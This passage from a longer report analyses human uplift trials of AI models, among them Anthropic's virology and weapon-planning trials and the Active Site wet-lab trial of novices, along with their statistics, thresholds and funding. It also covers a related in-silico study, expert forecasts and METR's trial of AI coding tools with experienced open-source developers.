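| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4.3 |

The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests the extra day may explain some of the difference, but with groups of ten, the difference could also be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but nobody produced a complete one, and the best still had two critical failures.

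Anthropic also revised its results for the Opus 4.5 group between cards without explaining why. It first reported an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures, then later 0.61 and 5.6. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to about 1.80, further below the threshold. Regrading or the exclusion of a participant could explain the change, but readers cannot tell whether either happened.

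### A threshold that moved

In February 2026 Anthropic also made its warning threshold for the virology trial much harder to reach, changing it from an average below 4.5 critical failures to one below 1.8. Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and expert advice, because the lower number better reflected the obstacles people meet when they take a complex protocol into a laboratory.

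Two months later, the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3. That score would have crossed the old threshold but fell far short of the new one.

The scientific argument for the change is reasonable. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, an average of four means that most people would fail. Anthropic also published the old number beside the new one, so outsiders can see the difference. But a company that changes its own threshold shortly before a stronger model would have crossed it invites suspicion, even if it acted in good faith. An outside body could have reduced that suspicion by approving the threshold, or at least reviewing the reasons for changing it.

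Anthropic describes some of these thresholds as "pre-registered" but does not cite a public registry. An internal record may still constrain the company's researchers, but outsiders cannot compare it with the published analysis.

The Mythos Preview card also describes a trial without a control group. Ten biologists with doctorates, all using the model, had up to 16 hours to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have been concerned if even one plan had been both credible and substantially improved by the model. Outside graders found no such plan. Zero out of ten is weak reassurance, because if one in ten such biologists could succeed with the model's help, a group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time. Without a control group, the trial could not measure uplift directly, so graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed and compare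 the results with those of earlier models.

### Automated tests did not simply replace people

For a while, Anthropic shifted from automated tests toward human trials, even though human trials are slow and expensive. By February 2026 its models did so well on most automated tests of the higher danger level that the scores could no longer rule out that level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on human trials and on red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. In April it dropped several automated tests, including one with flaws in its tasks and scoring.

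Anthropic also added a test, developed with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model analyses and designs biological sequences. It compared eight attempts by each model with the scores of 57 people who had done the same test. This comparison shows how a model performs against skilled people, but not how much better those people would do with its help.

As a small addition to the Mythos Preview virology trial, Anthropic had the model write five protocols on its own, with extra software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for protocols by the 12 biologists who worked with the model. Five attempts are too few to show that the model did better alone. But if later models repeat the pattern, a human trial will add little information about how good a written protocol a trained biologist could get from the model. It would still help show whether a novice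 can ask the right questions or notice a mistake.

Anthropic's system cards from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview do not report a new planning trial with novices. This is understandable, since the company already gives these models safeguards designed to stop novices from misusing them, but it ended a series of results that was useful to everyone else. Using Deloitte's updated marking scheme, Anthropic had calculated an uplift of 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for the newer Opus 4. A comparable figure for a 2026 model would have shown whether this increase continued.

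### What only the developer could do

The strongest argument for these trials is Anthropic's access to its own models. It could give participants Opus 4 without safeguards before the public had any version of it, and use the result to set the conditions of release. In 2024, by contrast, RAND could only guess how much refusals had affected its scores. Outside researchers who wait for a public release are too late to influence that model's safeguards, though they can influence those on the next one.

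Testing a model that never refuses also shows what might happen if safeguards failed or someone stole the model. The trial does not show how much help an ordinary Claude user would get, because the model it tested had no safeguards. Anyone who quotes the uplift of 2.53 should mention this.

The advantage is somewhat smaller because the models in Anthropic's human trials are not always the ones it releases. Recruiting people and grading their work takes weeks, and training continues during that time. For Opus 4.5 and later models, Anthropic ran these trials on earlier versions and used automated tests to check that they were about as capable as the final ones. This is a sensible compromise, but it means that applying the trial results to the released models depends on automated tests, which Anthropic itself considers less informative than human trials.

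Some outsiders do get early access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. Experts can look for dangerous answers in that time, but participants in the Opus 4.5 virology trial needed four days to do the task, and their work then had to be graded. Ho and Berg also note that companies may find it simpler to run evaluations themselves than to coordinate with another organisation.

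Vetted access could narrow the gap. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, approved life scientists can now apply to use advanced biological capabilities that the company restricts for other customers. An academic group could in principle use this access to run an uplift trial, but the group would still need Anthropic's permission, and the trial would usually start after the release decision.

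### What outsiders have to take on trust

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards. Like Anthropic, they held that the tests made it plausible that Opus 4 could enable an amateur to build a weapon, and could not rule it out. They did not think the evidence showed that it could. They stressed that written tests leave out physical laboratory skills and access to equipment.

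They were much less satisfied with the trial as published evidence. They felt that readers could do little more than take Anthropic's word for the results, because the company had not released Deloitte's marking scheme or explained where the thresholds came from.

Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive. This is a good reason to keep the marking scheme private, since a list of the steps a successful plan needs would be useful to an attacker. But sensitivity does not explain why Anthropic left out the range of possible scores, the definition of the ± figures, how it assigned people to groups and how many people it excluded. These details would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic also says it gives its complete assessment to the outside partners that test its models.

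Readers cannot know whether they have seen every trial, because there is no public list of Anthropic's trials. Anthropic's later cards give results for a virology trial of Opus 4 that the Opus 4 card does not list. Anthropic may have run it after publishing that card, or may have left it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) described a laboratory pilot from the previous year in which Claude gave its users no measurable advantage. The pilot had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well at the basic procedures, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a result that did not support its concerns.

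Most of these criticisms are possible only because Anthropic published more than its competitors. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table, it was the only one of seven companies credited with a trial measuring uplift in people. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, and noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set no clear thresholds for their evaluations. A fair comparison therefore has to count other companies' missing trials against them.

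By September 2026, the debate had moved to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and the public Claude Fable 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached its new threshold for helping well-resourced groups create novel weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. A group of outside reviewers agreed that this was likely on the public evidence, but objected that Anthropic had relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, of whom only three had assessed chemical weapons.

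The reviewers also suspected that the sequence-design test understated what the model could do. They estimated that human participants had received two to ten times the resources the model had, measured by computing prices and specialists' pay. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had given outsiders an early version to test for other dangers. They proposed that an independent body examine all the private data and publish its own conclusion.

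In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgement because the models had outgrown its clearest tests. It also reported finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have made it underestimate the model. These admissions make the company seem more candid, but they also strengthen the case for an outside check, because readers cannot recalculate an expert's opinion as they could a ratio.

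### Is bad news more believable?

The Opus 4 result went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest because it supported extra security and filters on a flagship product, safeguards that Anthropic described as a significant investment. People usually give more weight to statements made against the speaker's own interest. A company that only wanted to sell Opus 4 could have pointed out that 2.53 was below 2.8 and released the model under the old rules.

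A less flattering interpretation is that the trial gave Anthropic evidence for its message that it takes catastrophic risk seriously. Four months after the release, Anthropic used the result in an essay arguing that developers and policymakers must pay attention to biological risk and supporting wider adoption of safety frameworks like its own. The essay also contrasted the finding with that of an earlier experiment, evidently RAND's, and attributed the difference to better models. Better models probably explain much of the difference, but Anthropic's participants, unlike RAND's, also had a version of the model that did not refuse requests.

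The cost to Anthropic was also limited. It still released Opus 4, and the new filters targeted a narrow range of requests that most customers would never make. The company must already have spent much of the money for the safeguards by the time it switched them on. A finding that forced it to cancel the model would have cost far more, and so would have been stronger evidence of good faith.

Neither a wish to look responsible nor a wish to avoid safeguards explains all of the results. If Anthropic had wanted only to look responsible, it would have had little reason to describe a laboratory pilot that found no uplift, or to raise the virology threshold so that Mythos Preview stayed below it. Its treatment of Opus 4 is also inconsistent with wanting only to avoid safeguards. The direction of the Opus 4 finding is believable mainly because the difference between the groups was so large. Anthropic's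 willingness to accept some disadvantage makes the direction slightly more believable, but it doesn't make the estimate of 2.53 more precise.

The later results call for more scepticism because they let Anthropic avoid ASL-4 safeguards, which would have been a bigger burden than ASL-3. The evidence against needing them included a ratio of 1.97 against a threshold of 2, a comparison with six controls and a trial with no controls. Anthropic's conclusions may well be right, since no participant in any of these trials produced a plan or protocol free of serious errors. But an independent repeat, with larger groups and a threshold that Anthropic could not change, would be most valuable for these findings. Anthropic has helped pay for one larger study with outside partners, a laboratory trial with novices.

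## The Active Site laboratory trial, paid for by industry and philanthropy

Anthropic's trials measured what people could write down. The largest public trial of what novices can do in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 people and gave them eight weeks to attempt the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI group was no more likely to complete those steps than the internet-only group.

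About four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to produce but not how, so they had to find their own instructions and choose their own materials and equipment. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task and a separate measurement task.

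The AI group started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. These models ran without safety classifiers (automated content filters). They may still have refused some requests because of their training, so participants may not have had models with all safeguards removed. The group also received GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last week. The trial therefore tested a mix of the models the three companies offered that summer, and its result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

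Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

### Nine successes among 153 people

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had made no difference, at least four of the nine people who succeeded would have been in the AI group about 76% of the time.

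The researchers planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the AI group, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they calculate that with so few successes in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the method they used to plan the trial, they would have needed about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

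The success rate was low partly because the chosen outcome required participants to complete a sequence of tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary, explains that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances of completing each task. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

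The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for that difference runs from −10 to +7 points, which excludes the gain of almost 22 points that the researchers had planned for. It does not exclude a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, which would add fewer than 7 points. The trial was therefore too small to tell whether AI doubles a small chance of success, which matters for biosecurity, but it was large enough to show that AI had not made this work easy for beginners.

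### A different headline from the same data

The individual tasks looked better for AI. The table shows the percentage of people in each group who succeeded.

| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |

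After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They fitted several versions and chose the one that best predicted data held back from it. This version accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. It includes far more successes than the nine in the main comparison, so it can give a more precise estimate.

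Under the model, AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated factor of 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

A newspaper could therefore report either that AI gave novices no advantage in making a virus or that it probably made them about 40% more successful at laboratory work, and both reports would describe the same 153 people. The first claim rests on the main outcome the researchers registered in advance. That outcome also matters most, because someone who fails at one step does not get a virus. The second claim rests on more data, but the researchers chose the analysis afterwards, and it includes tasks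 outside the core sequence. Both intervals include zero effect. The researchers reported both figures in their abstract, which makes it harder to accuse them of hiding the less convenient one.

A sponsor that wanted a positive finding could have emphasized the cell culture results. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group kept cells alive, compared with 62.5% of the control group (p = 0.025). People in the full AI group also reached this goal about six days sooner on average. But the first comparison leaves out people who dropped out, which can create a selection effect. Unlike OpenAI in 2024, the researchers also made no correction for testing several secondary outcomes, arguing that each task measures a separate skill.

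The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress even if they did not finish. But the 21 results are not independent, because the same people attempted all the steps.

### Who paid, and who could stop publication

The researchers thank Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for funding the trial. They do not say how much each gave. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the Forum's founding members. Three of these companies made the models in the trial, so they had a direct interest in the result.

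The trial's philanthropic and industry funders were not entirely separate, because the Packard Foundation and the four companies already had a working relationship. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* names Packard and the companies as partners in the AI Safety Fund, the Forum's grant programme for safety research. The trial's researchers credit the Forum itself and do not mention this programme.

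Sentinel Bio's own money is harder to trace. The Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA* describes it as a philanthropic biosecurity fund with a near-term emphasis on risks where new technology and biology meet. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* summarises a page on which Sentinel Bio reports advising an external donor to give $1,076,000 to a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University. Sentinel Bio therefore directs other people's money at least some of the time, but this does not show whose money went to Active Site, which matters for the same reasons as the identity of RAND's donors.

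Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, also had some say over publication because each had one representative on Active Site's ten-member advisory board. Sentinel Bio's representative was its chief executive, Claire Qureshi. The board, made up of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, advised on the trial's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

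Such a board was justified because a paper on how novices learn to make viruses could contain details that help an attacker. Two votes out of ten are not enough to win a decision. But the researchers do not explain how the board voted, or whether one objection could delay a paper or remove a passage. The trial was also not much of a test of the board, because AI companies could comfortably publish its main result. It gives no evidence of how the board would have handled a finding that their models had made virus production five times more likely to succeed.

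The funders also commented on parts of the design, though the researchers state that the funders had no authority over it or over how the trial ran. Developers' employees helped more directly. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank 15 people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with "study design and operations", but do not specify what each person did. Advice on getting the best out of a model could make a trial more realistic, but suggestions for a harder task or a shorter deadline could make uplift harder to find. Readers cannot tell from the published record which kinds of advice the employees gave.

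The researchers declared no competing interests, which is defensible if the declaration refers to their personal finances. They disclosed the grants and board seats elsewhere in the paper. But Active Site depends on grants for this kind of work and invites funders to support more of it. Anyone who read only the declaration would miss the most important facts about the trial's independence.

The two funders on the board probably hoped for opposite results, which gave each a reason to watch the other. This mutual scrutiny is less useful against preferences they share, such as wanting more studies of this kind.

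### What limited their influence

Several features of the trial made its result difficult to manipulate. Active Site registered the design and main outcome before participants began work. An independent statistician assigned people to groups with a program that used public random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers had registered in advance when the program would take these numbers, so nobody could rerun the draw until the groups looked favourable.

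Two coordinators collected participants' samples under code numbers and shuffled the two groups' samples together before the assessors received them. The coordinators had no part in the design, assessment or analysis. The investigators, data analysts and other staff did not know who had AI. Participants knew whether they had it, and the groups worked in separate rooms. But most of the outcomes were physical measurements, which leave much less room for judgement than the written plans that experts graded for Anthropic.

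The researchers also published their analysis code, so outsiders can check how they arrived at 1.42, which is not possible for Anthropic's figure of 2.53.

The researchers made some changes to the trial and its analysis. The registered plan called for a two-proportion z-test, an approximation that works badly with only nine successes. They replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, and registered the full analysis plan after the trial had started but before anyone working on the analysis knew who was in which group. On the second day, they let people who narrowly failed the warm-up move on to the main tasks. After the trial ended, they lowered the success threshold for producing the virus to one fifth of the original because, they said, participants had received too little material to reach it. They set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve.

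Active Site changed a success threshold after the data were in. The people who made the change did not know which samples came from the AI group, so they could not choose a threshold to favour either side. That removes the most obvious reason to suspect a change that would normally be alarming, especially with so few successes. The change still weakens the claim that the trial followed a fixed plan, because the people who made it could have seen how many participants passed overall. Anthropic also changed a threshold between two of its virology trials, but its staff knew which model they were testing.

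### Too slow for a release

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, works at METR. In an essay for METR, he says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were in the laboratory. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

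An eight-week trial cannot fit into a two-week gap, however willing the developer is. Developers run small trials like Anthropic's partly for this reason. A large trial can produce more precise results, but for models that the public has already been using for months.

Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases. Companies would still run quick automated tests on each model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do. If a trial showed that a released model was more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards.

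Righetti acknowledges that this plan works only if a release is reasonably reversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters later, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The plan also assumes that society can tolerate a higher risk for the months between trials. He therefore wants companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

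Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. By his figures, one well-known set of automated biology tests cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million, so a trial is not unusually expensive. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and giving the participants another model adds little. He suggests that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Pooled contributions would repeat Active Site's arrangement, including its problems. Righetti's employer, METR, accepts no money from AI companies, but he helped lead a trial that their industry body partly paid for. Few other funders seem ready to spend $1.9 million on a single experiment.

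### Similar models, very different results

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came out eight days after Active Site's paper and seemed to contradict it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants also had. Novices with AI answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

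Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5, which is still a large effect. The interval for the odds ratio is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

The trial was less rigorous than Active Site's. It had 57 participants, but ten of them did most of the written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The other 47 usually did one coding problem each, either with or without AI. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they were less typical novices. A few found the questions from two public tests online, and the researchers ended one of those tests early. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but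 the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

These weaknesses could change the estimate, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between the two studies. A chatbot can answer a written question directly, and the models often scored higher alone than novices using them. A chatbot cannot hold a pipette, and it can notice that cells look unhealthy only if someone uploads a photograph. In Active Site's AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

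In one of the online tests, a long virology problem, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, which are statistically similar scores. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed much of the AI group's advantage. The test is weak evidence because participants also received incomplete instructions, but it suggests that uplift can disappear even in computer-based tasks if the control group already has the right source.

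Sponsorship explains the different results less well. The authors worked for Scale AI (which supplies data and testing to AI developers), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Their acknowledgements name no outside funder, which suggests that the organisations covered the costs themselves. Scale AI describes the study as a partnership with the other three.

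SecureBio also has ties to both philanthropy and industry. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a three-year, $4 million grant made in November 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the Forum's AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the eight sets of questions in the study. SecureBio has also accepted a grant from the OpenAI Foundation for work on detecting outbreaks. It says its AI team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant will not influence what it says about OpenAI's models.

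Both trials involved organisations with links to AI companies and to philanthropists worried about biosecurity, yet one found no clear effect and the other found a large one. The comparison is imperfect because the participants, procedures and model settings also differed. Active Site's data provide cleaner evidence that the result depends on which outcome is measured. With the same people, funders and models, the ratio was 0.79 for finishing the sequence and 1.25 for keeping cells alive.

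### What forecasters had expected

During the trial, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of its results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

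| Forecasters | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

These forecasts prevent readers from claiming afterwards that the result was obvious. The median respondent expected AI to raise novices' success rate from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 percentage points, while the data allow a gain of at most about 7. The forecast also implies that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. Experts were clearly too optimistic about novices, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

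Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for all of the change.

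That is a small revision after such a large surprise, which suggests that most respondents did not think the danger depended mainly on complete beginners. They still considered the trial relevant, though. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

### Reassurance and its critics

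Some readers thought the result confirmed that hands-on skill still protects against amateur bioweapons. Righetti himself thinks it suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from automated tests. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia essay, considered the two studies together and concluded that AI was removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The main risk it described, which neither trial tested, was that a novice could design an experiment with AI and then pay trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out.

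A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicated the division between thinking and doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at how participants chose materials for the DNA task, a step that required no laboratory skill. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group were listed as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several options, and only 29 ended up using materials and a method that could have worked.

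Twelve of the 56 people in the AI group (21%) succeeded at this task. Among the 29 who made good choices, the success rate was 41%, so physical skill may have been a smaller barrier than it first appeared. But those 29 may have been the most capable in the laboratory, so 41% may be too high for a typical novice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a trial with current models could find more uplift.

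Active Site had thanked staff from both SecureBio and RAND for help with the trial, so the two organizations were not complete outsiders. They still challenged the trial's interpretation in their analysis, which required access to the participants' records. No developer-run trial of biological misuse has had a comparable public re-examination.

Other critics thought Active Site had studied the wrong people. They argued that trained biologists would learn to exploit AI long before beginners did, so a trial of novices would reveal the danger too late. Past attackers also had expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. On this view, someone with partial training who is stuck on one problem has the most to gain from a chatbot.

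Both novices and experts deserve study. The usual argument for studying novices is that they vastly outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the United States would contain more than 300 such people, but probably none among its few hundred thousand biologists with doctorates. That calculation assumes that expertise and intent are unrelated, and it ignores how much more harm an expert could do. Righetti also calls for trials with experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define.

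Critics also questioned the trial's realism. Participants received hourly pay, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help online. A determined attacker would face none of these limits, and the researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, so some of the conditions made success more likely.

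Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models and users improve, but it does not appear to have published a second trial. Forecasters who knew the first result expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If they are right, and 6.6% of the control group succeeds again, a trial of the same size would again be too small to detect the difference reliably. To have a 90% chance of detecting even the 2030 difference, Active Site would need about 700 people per group, unless it chose a less demanding main outcome or gave participants more time.

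## METR's trial with open-source programmers

Programming trials are easier to run than biology trials because the work is legal, happens at a desk and needs no special version of a model. In July 2025 METR, Righetti's employer, published a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI. Almost nobody had predicted this result, and the programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.

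*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each participant listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. They split up any task likely to take more than two hours. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each task.

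METR randomised tasks, not people, so each programmer served as their own control. This avoided a serious weakness of RAND's exercise with 12 teams, where the result could depend on which group happened to get the most skilled people. Listing the tasks in advance avoided a problem with studies that count lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or by leading people to split one job into several.

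On tasks where METR allowed AI, participants could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone could buy these tools, so METR didn't need an AI company's permission to run the trial. On the other tasks, participants could use search engines but no generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. They timed their own work and usually recorded their screens.

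### Nineteen per cent slower

Participants completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer on average when METR allowed AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 |
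| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 |
| Participants' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Participants' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 |
| Measured | +19% | 71 |

The trial's evidence that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is much stronger than its evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes within two percentage points of no effect, but even its lower end is far from the 20% time saving that participants thought they had made.

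The size of the slowdown also depends on the method. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%. But judging by the participants' forecasts, the tasks on which METR allowed AI were slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for forecast difficulty, which gives 19%. Other methods gave different figures but still showed a slowdown.

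The screen recordings show that on tasks with AI, participants spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the AI's unreliability and the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects. They found evidence against six and could not settle the other nine. They warned that the trial was too small to test the causes separately.

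### METR's money and its people

METR refuses money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that donors brought together by that initiative had committed about $38 million to a joint project with RAND on tests for dangerous AI capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

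OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supported METR in kind, with access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill use. METR calls the quantity of free tokens significant. A company could withdraw this support if it disliked METR's findings, but that threat would have had little effect on this trial, which used tools that anyone could buy.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and LawZero's *Beth Barnes* records that she also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist. Barnes has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI later told her by email that it would release her from that promise. She thought signing the agreement had probably affected her somewhat, because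 she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. METR does receive such information, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for it.

Barnes also named informal pressures. A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. METR faces these pressures even though it refuses company money, because much of its other work requires access that only the companies can give.

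METR has tightened its rules on personal gifts. METR's *FYI*, an appeal to donors apparently from 2025, said the organisation was open to donations from employees of AI companies, but it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. This closes a gap, since an employee's salary and shares come from the company. But METR ran the trial in early 2025, when the looser rule probably applied, so it may have received money from AI company employees even if it took none from the companies themselves.

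METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. A study of programmers may not count as such a report, even though its result could affect sales of Cursor and Claude.

METR employees designed the trial, analysed the data and decided what to publish. Becker and colleagues thank 26 reviewers for comments on the design and drafts, but at least five of those reviewers are now on METR's technical staff, so the review was not entirely external. METR also released the data and code, which give outsiders a better way to check the analysis than the list of reviewers does.

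### Who found it credible

The press covered the result immediately. Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) limited the finding to experienced programmers working on code they knew. Other coverage was less restrained. According to Tsai's *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), the journalist Thomas Claburn wrote that AI had led the participants to hallucinate, much as the tools themselves do.

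Sceptics of AI welcomed the trial because it tested coding, the industry's best example of a use for AI. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus (2025) called the finding shocking and said he always cited coding when asked what generative AI was good for. In *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, a contributor to Bucknell University's website wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to read the paper before counting on AI to shrink their workforces.

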